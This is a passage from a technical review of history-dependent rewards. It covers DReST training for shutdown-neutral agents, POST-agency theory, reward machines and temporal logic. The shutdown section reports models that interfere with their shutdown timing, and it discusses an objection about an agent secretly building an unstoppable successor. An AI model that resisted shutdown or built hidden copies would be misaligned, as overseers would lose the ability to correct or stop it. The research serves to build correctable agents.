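In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to train an agent that has no preference about when it stops, rather than listing forbidden actions. They use a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

The agent plays the same short episode many times. Each run is a "mini-episode", and the whole series is a "meta-episode". In each run the agent can choose between different lengths, for example by pressing a button that delays shutdown. In mini-episode $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

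$$\lambda^{N_i(\ell) - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

- $\ell$ is the length the agent chose this time, and $N_i(\ell)$ is the number of earlier mini-episodes with that length.
- $k$ is the number of lengths available.
- $m$ is the largest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of that length.
- $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by $m$ gives the best run of each length the same value. In the paper's main example, the best coin in a short run is worth 2 and the best in a long run is worth 3. Ignoring discounting over time, collecting either one earns $c/m = 1$. An agent that collected only a coin worth 1 in a short run would earn half as much. The other factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. $(i-1)/k$ is the number of times each length would have come up if the agent had chosen them equally often, so the factor is above 1 for lengths it has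 chosen less often than that and below 1 for lengths it has chosen more often.

Here is a run of four mini-episodes with $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, where the agent always collects the best coin:

| Mini-episode | Length chosen | Earlier runs of that length | Exponent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.949 |
| 3 | short | 0 | −1 | 1.111 |
| 4 | long | 2 | 0.5 | 0.949 |

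The total is 4.009. Four long runs would earn only 3.702, and strict alternation would earn 4.108.

An agent with a memory would therefore alternate, or follow some other fixed schedule, and would never need to choose at random. To prevent this, the designer makes all the mini-episodes look identical and gives the agent no record of earlier ones. The reward depends on the history, but the policy can't. All the agent can choose is a probability $p$ of a long run, the same every time. Each earlier long run multiplies the reward for another long run by 0.9, and likewise for short runs, so the expected total is

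$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} 0.9^{-\frac{i-1}{2}} \left[\, p\,(1 - 0.1p)^{i-1} + (1-p)\,(0.9 + 0.1p)^{i-1} \right]$$

This is 3.702 at $p = 1$, 3.932 at $p = 0.75$ and 4.008 at $p = 0.5$. If the agent chooses one length more often than the other, the reward for that length has on average shrunk more, so the agent gains by moving some probability to the other length.

Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, every optimal policy chooses all lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible in a run of each length. With a single mini-episode, the two lengths would tie, so randomising would be no better than always choosing one.

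The agent isn't trained to always choose the short run, because an agent that preferred short runs might give something up to bring its shutdown forward.

### What the trained agents did

The experiments measure neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, $-\sum_\ell P(\ell)\log_2 P(\ell)$. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the expected share of coins the agent collects, out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

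In the 2024 work, published in 2025, Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. Each agent played 131,072 mini-episodes in a small grid with walls, three coins and a delay button. The agents used a basic learning method that stores a separate policy for each situation, so the test couldn't show whether the behaviour carries over to new grids.

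Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested that with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with designs the agents had never seen. In a later write-up of the project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written prompts. A typical prompt asks for a policy memo. The default run allows a memo that scores 7 or 6, and a longer run allows one that scores 10 or 8. The model should choose at random between the 7 and the 10 and avoid the other two.

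| Test | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents, training grid | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| PPO, unseen grids | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C, unseen grids | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B, unseen tasks | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unseen tasks | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

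The higher usefulness on unseen grids surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choice reduces overfitting.

A designer will rarely know $m$ exactly for a realistic task. To see how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by $m$ and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to roughly an 89-to-11 split, for every value from 0.1 to 10.

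Choosing at random between two lengths isn't the same as leaving shutdown alone, so the language models also faced 500 prompts unlike any in their training. In one of them, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, which would leave a draft that scores 9. The model can spend time on changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but each draft would then score one point less. The expected scores are

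$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 9 = 6.0 \qquad\quad 0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 8 = 6.5$$

A model that maximises its expected score would therefore interfere. A neutral model wouldn't, because interfering lowers the score for both shutdown times.

| Model | Mean probability of interfering, before and after DReST | Share of prompts where interfering was the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
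| Qwen3-8B | 0.620 → 0.297 | 0.594 → 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.418 → 0.227 | 0.530 → 0.000 |

A system that samples its answers would still interfere on 23% to 30% of such prompts, even though the second pair of figures looks like near-total success. In an earlier version with a smaller Llama model, where interfering meant influencing a human overseer, the rate fell from 91% to 47%.

Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured interfering when this improved the score for both shutdown times, as a neutral agent should. Llama had become reluctant to interfere even then, so it may have learned to avoid options that mention changing the shutdown time. Both models are small, and a multiple-choice question is very different from a real opportunity to resist shutdown.

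### From random choice to neutrality, premise by premise

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the theoretical case. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. DReST is meant to produce agents that satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but never between trajectories of different lengths.

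No single utility scale can represent such an agent's preferences. It has no preference between a short trajectory and either a poor long one or a good long one, yet it prefers the good long one to the poor one. Thornley compares this to somebody who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, still can't choose when the mint comes with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint. This pattern is how POST avoids Thornley's own theorem. If an agent's preferences fit on one scale and it were indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, any small improvement to the long one would make it prefer the long one, giving it a reason to stay on.

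In the real world, an agent chooses between lotteries over trajectories, since it can rarely be sure when it will stop. Thornley and colleagues extend POST to lotteries as follows:

1. An agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Given POST, it therefore has no preference between lotteries with no lengths in common.
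2. The agent's preferences don't run in a circle, and they aren't arbitrary. That is, if it has any preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it prefers whichever is better in enough cases and worse in none. These conditions conflict, so the agent has no such preferences.

The proof of the second step uses six lotteries over three equally likely cases. The numbers are amounts of money for the user:

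| Lottery | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

A is better than B in the first two cases, and in the third their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. If being better in two cases out of three is enough, the agent prefers A to B. By the same reasoning, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, so its preferences form a cycle. Longer tables can produce such cycles under stricter thresholds.

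The agent can then have preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to exactly the same lengths. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent's real choices are all of this kind, because it never rules out any length completely. Resisting might mean a 1% chance of an early shutdown and allowing it a 99% chance, but both lengths are possible either way. So the agent won't toss a coin over whether to resist, as one might fear. Three more premises settle what it does:

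3. An agent that has no preference between some outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. Somebody who is happy to let a wheel pick their ice cream won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. With POST, this gives neutrality: if one option is better for some length and at least as good for every other, the agent chooses it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.
4. Resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. For every way of resisting there is therefore a way of allowing shutdown that is better for some length and worse for none.
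5. The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one.

It follows that the agent doesn't resist, even if all it wants is paperclips.

Much of the argument depends on the third premise. Thornley and colleagues defend it partly by pointing to ordinary training, in which an agent chooses at random between two identical cups of coffee because the user doesn't care which one arrives, and loses reward if it bribes the barista to get one of them. A DReST agent chooses at random because varying its choices earns more reward. Whether it also refuses to give anything up for a particular length is therefore an empirical question, and the speech-writing test only partly confirms that it does.

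### Objections and replies

One of several objections in the comments on Thornley's earlier forum post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, concerns a paperclip-making agent that secretly builds a successor with no off switch. People would fight the successor if they knew about it, so secrecy produces more paperclips even when the agent itself keeps running. Openness is then not better for every length, and the fourth premise fails. The copy that slips past the gate exposes much the same gap. Thornley accepted the point and offered a partial reply. If the agent builds openly and nobody shuts it down, people are probably more cooperative than it had thought, which makes openness look better. The commenter doubted this and objected that the agent's behaviour would depend on what it expects in extremely unlikely situations.

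The same commenter argued that if training could make POST carry over from toy environments to the real world, it could do the same for honesty, which would solve the problem more directly. Thornley replied that POST is easier to train because the condition is simple and the length of a run is easy to observe, which makes the reward accurate. The commenter doubted that the condition is simple for an AI.

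Another commenter questioned whether DReST rewards neutrality. In a complex task, the agent would pick a length at random at the start and then plan carefully for that length. Suppose the agent plans a long run, and a bystander has a 20% chance of ending the run before the agent has collected anything. Leaving aside the discount for repetition, the plan is worth 0.8. If the agent can get rid of the bystander by giving up 0.05 of reward, the plan is worth 0.95, so the training reward favours doing so. A neutral agent would leave the bystander alone, since removing him lowers the value of a long run from 1 to 0.95 and adds nothing to a short one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* recommends using DReST in deterministic environments, which have no such bystanders, so neutrality in other environments has to come from generalisation.

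Agents with incomplete preferences can also accept a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free, and this loss might lead them to complete their preferences. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score the maximum on usefulness while passing up coins worth far more, because usefulness counts only the coins available in a run of the chosen length. In the example with coins worth 2 and 3, a DReST agent collects 2.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 3. If the coin in the longer run were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

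Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley's answer relies on a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's value over all possible lengths and ignores how likely each length is. For the speech, leaving the chances alone gives $4 + 9 = 13$ and interfering gives $3 + 8 = 11$. But the agent would accept a plan that lowers the early score to 3 and raises the late score to 12, because that gives 15. It can therefore still give up some early score for a higher late score, but it won't give up any score to make the longer length more likely, even when its user would be glad of the extra time.

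## Turning a history-based reward into a machine the agent can track

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value for each action in each state, so they can handle a history-based reward only if the state includes a memory of the relevant past. For the coffee robot, that memory is the single bit that records whether a request is open.

For more complicated rewards, a small memory is hard to find by hand. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues showed how to compute one automatically if the designer writes the reward in temporal logic.

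### Temporal logic and the memory it needs

Temporal logic adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Bacchus and colleagues use operators that look backwards, because an agent should earn its reward for what has already happened:

- "Previously A": A was true one step ago.
- "Once A": A is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- "Always A": A is true now and was true at every earlier step.
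- "A since B": B was true at some step, possibly the current one, and A has been true at every step after that.

The designer attaches a number to each formula, and the agent receives that number at every step where the formula is true. Let C be "somebody asks for coffee" and G be "the robot serves a cup". The coffee reward is 1 for the formula "G and previously (not G since C)", which is true when the robot serves a cup and has not already served one since an earlier request.

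"Since" seems to require the whole history, but one stored bit is enough. "A since B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A since B" was already true one step ago. Let $c_t$ and $g_t$ be the indicators of C and G at step $t$, and let $u_t$ be the indicator of "not G since C", meaning that a request is open. Then

$$u_t = c_t + (1 - c_t)(1 - g_t)\,u_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = g_t\,u_{t-1}$$

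If the steps are quiet, request, quiet, cup, cup, then $u_t$ is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the reward is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

Bacchus and colleagues apply such rules in reverse, a process they call regression. Given a formula and the current state, they compute what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. Repeating this produces a list of facts to remember, which they attach to each state as a label. One of their examples rewards the agent if Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. With only P and Q to observe, the original problem has four states. In the two where Q is true, the label must record whether P was true at each of the last two steps, so each state needs four versions. In the two where Q is false, there is no reward now, and only the previous value of P matters for the next step, so each state needs two versions. The enlarged problem therefore has 12 states.

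An optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the original one, and the agent can keep the label up to date just by observing the ordinary states.

Small differences in the formula can greatly change the size of the memory, and tracking a deadline takes much less memory than tracking an exact delay. For example, "P was true exactly ten steps ago" requires a record of the last ten steps, which has $2^{10}$ or 1,024 possible values. "P was true at some point in the last ten steps" requires only the number of steps since P was last true, which has 11 possible values if everything above ten counts as one.

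### Rewriting the formula during the episode

Thiébaux and colleagues use operators that refer to the future and a special symbol, \$, which means "the agent receives the reward now". For example, "not p until (p and \$)" rewards the agent the first time p happens. Their "until" doesn't require p ever to happen.

Their method, progression, keeps the formula itself as the memory. After each step, it replaces the formula with whatever remains to be satisfied from the next step on. It also has to determine whether the agent should receive a reward:

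1. Assume that there is no reward at this step, and rewrite the formula.
2. If the result is a contradiction, only a reward can make the formula true. Give the reward, and rewrite the original formula again on that assumption.

Under the formula "not p until (p and \$)", the agent receives no reward while p is false, and the formula stays the same. When p is first true, assuming no reward leads to a contradiction, so the agent receives the reward. Rewriting the formula with the reward included gives "true", which imposes no further requirements, so later occurrences of p bring no reward.

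A complete reward is a set of formulas with weights. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two:

- "Not p until (p and \$)" has weight 5.2 and rewards the first p.
- "Always (if q, then always \$)" has weight 7.3 and rewards every step from the first q onwards.

Over four steps, this gives:

| Step | True now | From the first formula | From the second formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
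| 1 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | q | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | p | 5.2 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| 4 | p | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

After step 2, the second formula has become "always \$". After step 3, nothing is left of the first. In indicator notation, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = 5.2\; p_t \prod_{i<t}(1 - p_i) \;+\; 7.3\Big[1 - \prod_{i \le t}(1 - q_i)\Big]$$

so the history-based reward is a weighted sum of indicators, with one term per formula.

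Progression needs only the current state and the current formula, so a planning program can create enlarged states as it reaches them and ignore the rest. Bacchus and colleagues' method produces the smallest possible set of labels, but it must first examine every state, which can take exponential time.

### Reward machines

Instead of deriving the memory from a formula, a designer can draw it directly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, develop an idea that they first proposed in 2018. A reward machine is a finite-state machine with these parts:

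- a finite set of machine states, with a starting state and possibly some end states;
- a set of events, such as "the robot reaches the office";
- a function $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$ that gives the next machine state, where $u$ is the current machine state and $\sigma$ is the set of events at this step;
- a function $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ that gives the reward.

A separate labelling function detects which events happened at each step.

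Their main example is a robot on a grid that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations, which we can take to be plants. The machine has two active states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | reaches the coffee machine | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | touches a plant | End | 0 |
| No coffee | anything else | No coffee | 0 |
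| Carrying coffee | reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | touches a plant | End | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | anything else | Carrying coffee | 0 |

In the history "office, coffee machine, corridor, office", the first visit to the office leaves the machine in the state "no coffee". Visiting the coffee machine changes the state to "carrying coffee", the corridor changes nothing, and the second visit to the office earns a reward of 1. The reward therefore depends on the order of events, unlike a product of indicators. In the history "coffee machine, plant", the episode ends at the second step with a total reward of 0.

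The robot also gets 0 for standing still, so if it has no chance of delivering coffee, it loses nothing by walking through a plant. A designer who wants to protect the plants in every case should put a negative reward on those two transitions.

The agent now chooses its action based on its square and the machine state. A grid of 12 by 9 squares has $108 \times 2 = 216$ combinations of square and state, compared with about a million different sequences of ten moves. The agent needs to know nothing else about its past. In the corridor, for example, the robot should head for the coffee machine if it has no coffee and for the office if it has some.

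In the general version, each machine state selects a reward function instead of a number. This is a compound reward in which event $i$ is "the machine is in state $i$". The machine is always in exactly one state, so the indicators add up to 1.

A designer can also attach a machine to an agent that already has a reward of its own. One such machine is a restraining bolt, an automaton that a program builds from a temporal-logic specification. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) add the automaton's reward to the environment's for both bolts and reward machines. For example, a robot that earns 1 per delivery might earn 3 more once it has checked every fire door. Despite its name, a restraining bolt in this form doesn't block any action, so the robot will skip the doors if checking them would mean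 missing more than three deliveries.

### Learning for every machine state at once

Any standard algorithm can learn on the 216 pairs, but it will learn to find its way around the office twice, once without coffee and once with it. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by reusing experience. After each real step from square $s$ to square $s'$, they compute what the machine would have done in each of its states $\bar u$, and they give the learning algorithm all of the results:

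$$(s, \bar u) \;\xrightarrow{\;a\;}\; (s', \delta_u(\bar u, \sigma)) \quad \text{with reward } \delta_r(\bar u, \sigma), \quad \text{for every } \bar u$$

Suppose the robot walks into the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning uses this step only to update the value of the move without coffee, which earned a reward of 0. With reuse, the step also updates the value of the same move with coffee, which would have earned a reward of 1. If all values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, the value with coffee rises to 0.5 before the robot has ever carried coffee.

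This reuse works because the machine state has no effect on where a move takes the robot. If a full cup made the robot slower, the environment's own state would have to include the cup. The learning algorithm must also be able to learn from actions its current policy wouldn't have chosen, as Q-learning can. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table of values still reaches an optimal policy with this reuse, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

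In the experiments, reuse beat ordinary learning on the same pairs every time. The difference was largest in a task where a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points. With reuse, it completed nine laps per episode on average by the end of training, while an ordinary agent was still no better than random after 30 million steps. Reuse helped because reaching one point while aiming for the other is useful experience. In a second task, the robot had to pass a series of markers and received its large reward only at the last one. Reuse helped only a little and unreliably there, because the extra experience about the earlier stages contained no more reward than the real experience did.

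A variant that learns a separate skill for each transition of the machine did best on that second task. But it learns each skill without accounting for what comes after, so its policy was often suboptimal. For example, the skill for getting coffee leads to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

Reuse reduces the amount of experience the agent needs but requires more computation. On a set of ten crafting tasks, training took about 49 minutes with reuse and 1.3 minutes without it. The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, whose every step takes real time, but less so for a fast simulator.

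### Guarantees on the amount of experience

A proof that learning eventually succeeds gives no indication of how long it takes. Trapasso and colleagues provide a bound with an algorithm called QR-Max, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. Writing $q$ for the machine state, they split the probability of the next pair into two factors:

$$P(s', q' \mid s, q, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\; P(q' \mid s', q)$$

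The first factor describes the environment and is the same for every machine state, so the agent has to learn it only once. The second describes the machine, which is deterministic, so the agent needs to see each of its transitions only once.

The algorithm is based on an older one, R-Max, which assumes that any action the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, so the agent goes and tries it. Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than a chosen margin worse than optimal is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The main term in the bound is the number of observations needed to complete the model:

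$$|S||A|\,m_E + |S||Q|\,m_Q \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad |S||Q||A|\,m$$

Here $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|Q|$ are the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states, and each $m$ is the number of observations required per item. With 108 squares, four actions, ten machine states, 39 observations per move (the number used in the experiments) and one per machine transition, the first expression equals 17,928 and the second equals 168,480.

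In the experiments, Trapasso and colleagues counted the steps until each algorithm's policy performed about as well as the optimal one, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max, given the machine | R-Max on pairs | Q-learning with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a letter and coffee, 10 × 10 grid | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| Office with ornaments to avoid, 12 × 9 grid | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
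| Maze with two coffee machines, 15 × 15 grid | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

In the maze, coffee from the nearer machine is worth 1 and coffee from the other is worth 1,000. Q-learning found the nearer machine first and took almost ten million steps to switch to the better one.

The guarantee applies when the sets of states and actions are finite and the agent can see which state the machine is in. A version for continuous states groups similar states together, and its guarantee also requires that the states within a group behave alike. On its test tasks, this version came close to the optimum in about 50 episodes, whereas a standard deep-learning agent needed more than 500.

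### Shaping the reward with the machine

The machine for the coffee task gives no reward until the delivery, so an untrained robot gets no sign that picking up coffee was useful. Potential-based shaping, the remedy suggested for the boat race, can provide such a sign. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it adds $\gamma\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{current})$ to each reward, where the potential $\Phi$ is a score that is 0 at the end of the episode.

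Toro Icarte and colleagues compute $\Phi$ from the machine alone. They pretend that the agent can trigger any machine transition in one step and work out the value of each machine state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, "carrying coffee" is worth 1 and "no coffee" is worth 0.9. The potential is minus this value, which gives:

| What the robot does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wanders without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
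| Collects coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Wanders with coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| Delivers the coffee | 1 | 2 |
| Touches a plant without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Touches a plant while carrying coffee | 0 | 1 |

A reward of 0.9 for trampling a plant is harmless in theory, because shaping adds the same discounted total of 0.9 to every history. An agent that wanders forever gets an extra 0.09 at each step, which totals $0.09/(1 - 0.9) = 0.9$. An agent that collects coffee at the first step and delivers it at the second gets an extra $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

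A time limit can break this equality. If the designer cuts the episode off after ten steps of wandering, the robot collects only $0.09 \times (1 - 0.9^{10})/0.1 = 0.59$. A robot that can't deliver in time would then earn more by stepping on a plant, which gives 0.9. The designer can fix this by treating the time limit as an end state too, with a potential of 0. Reversing the sign of $\Phi$ also preserves the best policy, and it gives a penalty of 0.9 or 1 for touching a plant.

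In the experiments, shaping sped up ordinary Q-learning and learning with reuse in grid environments. It didn't help in environments with continuous states, probably because the potential changes only when the machine state does. The robot therefore gets no indication from shaping of whether it is getting closer to the coffee machine.

### Counting, deadlines and degrees

A machine with a fixed number of states can't count without limit, so it can't track some history-based rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. Thiébaux and colleagues give another example, a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right.

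A machine can count up to a known maximum, but it needs a state for each count. Suppose the coffee robot owes one cup for each request, instead of one cup clearing them all. If at most five requests can be open, the machine needs six states. With no maximum, the natural solution is a counter that goes up with each request and down with each cup that answers one. Work from 2023 on counting automata extends reward machines in this way. The counter makes the set of pairs infinite, so the agent can't learn a separate value for each and has to generalise from small counts to large ones. Machines without counters remain common. For example, *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) lists counting among the things its system can't express.

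Combining tasks multiplies the number of machine states. A robot that must collect both coffee and mail, in either order, needs four states before the final delivery: neither, coffee only, mail only, and both. Eight such errands need 256 states, which makes 27,648 pairs of position and machine state on the office grid. Reusing each real step across all machine states then takes 256 updates. The factored model of Trapasso and colleagues is less affected, because only its smaller term grows with the number of machine states.

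A finite machine can track deadlines of a fixed number of steps. Bacchus and colleagues also show how to reward speed by adding up several deadlines. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 if a cup comes within one step of the request, another 0.3 if it comes within two, and another 0.2 if it comes within three. The total reward is then 1 after one step, 0.5 after two, 0.2 after three and nothing later. Adalat and Belardinelli suggest adding operators such as "within the next $t$ steps" and looser ones such as "soon" to their graded logic, but leave this to future work.

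What their 2025 system does add is memory for degrees. Alongside its finite states, each monitor has registers that store numbers. For "always A", a register keeps the lowest degree to which A has held so far, and for "eventually A", the highest. One of their tasks is to balance a pole on a cart. The pole counts as balanced to the degree

$$\frac{0.209 - |\text{angle}|}{0.209}$$

and not at all beyond 0.209 radians. If the angle is 0.05, then 0.12, then 0.08, the degrees are 0.76, 0.43 and 0.62. The register for "always balanced" contains 0.76, 0.43 and 0.43, since a later recovery can't undo the wobble.

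The benefit varied a lot between tasks. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm, average task completion was 94.8% with degrees and 4.8% with true-or-false conditions. On the small grid Frozen Lake, degrees did slightly worse, at 59.0% against 62.2%. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that simple distance measures on such grids ignore obstacles and can lead the agent the wrong way.

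The construction also has a gap, because the enlarged state includes the environment's state and the monitor's state but not the registers. While the pole is upright, a register could hold 1 or 0.43 depending on an earlier wobble, so the same step can earn different rewards. To make the reward Markov again, the designer has to include the registers in what the agent observes.

### Learning the machine from examples

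When nobody has written the machine, a program can try to infer it from recorded histories and their rewards. The basic principle is to add a state only when the records require one. Suppose the records contain "office" with reward 0 and "coffee machine, office" with reward 1. Reaching the office earned different rewards in the two histories, so the smallest machine that fits both has two states.

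The smallest machine that fits the recorded histories may still be wrong. If the robot never touched a plant in any of them, a machine that leaves out plants fits perfectly. Inference is therefore least reliable for rare and harmful events, and the designer should make sure the records include some, perhaps from a simulator.

Errors in the labels cause a different problem. If the detector misses a coffee pickup once, the records contain "office" with reward 1 as well as "office" with reward 0, and no deterministic machine fits both. The inference methods that Toro Icarte and colleagues reviewed all assume correct labels. Some newer methods tolerate noise, but according to Parac and Ardon, they still need someone to supply the labelling function.

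### Generating the machine from a sentence

Parac and Ardon's system starts from a description in plain English. A language model first lists the events that the tasks mention, then writes a reward machine for each task. A vision-language model serves as the labelling function by answering questions about images, such as whether a drawer is open. Gemma-4-31B served as both models.

The experimenters tested the first part on 12 tasks, with ten runs each. One task was to visit six objects, always red before blue and blue before green. In 114 of the 120 runs, the generated machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six were malformed, which is better than being well-formed but wrong, because a program can detect malformed machines automatically. When the experimenters supplied the list of events, all 120 machines were correct. The commands in these tasks are short and fairly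 clear. A request like "bring coffee when somebody asks" would be harder, because it doesn't specify whether one cup is enough for two requests.

Recognising events in images was less reliable. On a simple grid, 99.6% of the labels were correct. In pictures of a robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube, 85.7% were correct overall, but only 59.0% were correct for "the window is fully open". The window was fully open in 36.1% of the pictures, so always answering "no" would have been right more often.

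Even a low error rate can do damage, because a single error can leave the machine in the wrong state. If a detector wrongly reports coffee in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report in 50 steps is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. After a false report, the machine stays in "carrying coffee", and the robot earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the office without coffee.

Parac and Ardon therefore track a probability for each machine state. Suppose the robot really picks up coffee in 2% of steps, and the detector reports 95% of real pickups and gives a false report in 1% of other steps. After the first report, the probability that the robot has coffee is

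$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.66$$

The reward is the change in the expected total, so reaching the office now earns about 0.66 instead of 1. This applies the earlier fractional indicator to a machine state. The calculation also uses known facts about the environment. For example, if a drawer can't open while locked, a false report that it is open doesn't change the state of a machine that still records it as locked.

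The table shows the share of episodes in which the trained agent completed its task:

| Task | Labels taken at face value | Probabilities tracked | Correct labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: six objects in colour order | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Robot arm: open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: put the cube in the drawer, open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Robot arm: close and lock the drawer and window | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

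Tracking probabilities compensated for most of the bad labels in every task except the last, the only one in which the model had to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window. Dividing the task into events also worked much better than asking the vision-language model to judge the whole task. For putting the cube in the drawer, agents trained on whole-task judgements succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 87% for agents trained with a reward machine.

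The system still depends on some human work. Parac and Ardon estimated how often the detector errs by comparing its answers with correct labels on a set of recorded episodes. They also trained all of these agents on machines written by experts, so the success rates exclude cases where the language model fails to produce a usable machine.

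## Training on scores for whole trajectories and transcripts

To use a reward machine, someone has to break the task into events. Judging a finished episode as a whole is often easier. For example, a customer can rate a conversation, and a developer can run tests on a finished program. The agent then gets a single number $R(h_n)$ for the full history and has to learn from it which of its actions were good.

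### Which action earned the score

Policy-gradient methods, which include the usual algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning, start from a policy that acts partly at random. After each episode, they make every action the agent took more likely if the score was above average, and less likely if it was below. Good and bad actions in the same episode are reinforced or discouraged together, so it takes many episodes to tell them apart.

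Suppose an episode has $n$ independent choices, the agent gets each one right with probability 1/2, and the score is the number of right choices. Let $x_t$ be $+\tfrac12$ if choice $t$ was right and $-\tfrac12$ if it was wrong. The update towards the right option at step $t$ is then proportional to

$$x_t \sum_{i} x_i = \tfrac14 + x_t \sum_{i \neq t} x_i$$

The first term is the signal, which is always 1/4. The second is noise from the other choices, with mean 0 and variance $(n-1)/16$. With 101 choices, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, ten times the signal, and the agent must average 100 episodes to reduce it to the size of the signal. If the agent got a separate mark for each choice, the update would be exactly 1/4 every time.

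Rewards after each step also help when actions have delayed effects. An action can't have caused the rewards that came before it, so the algorithm can leave those out when it evaluates the action. In this example, that removes half of the noise variance on average. If the only reward is a single score at the end, the algorithm has no earlier rewards to leave out.

The form of the score matters even more than when it is given. If the score is a sum, each of the 101 choices has a fixed effect, so 102 well-chosen episodes are enough to solve for all the effects and the constant. If the score is an all-or-nothing product, finding the right combination may take up to $2^{101}$ episodes. If each choice were marked as it was made, the agent would make at most 101 mistakes.

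When the reward depends on history, the agent also has to learn what to remember. In the method of Kar and colleagues, the agent updates a summary $S_t$ from its previous summary, its last action and the new observation, then chooses an action based on the summary alone. Their policy-gradient theorem gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters $\theta$ raises the expected reward fastest:

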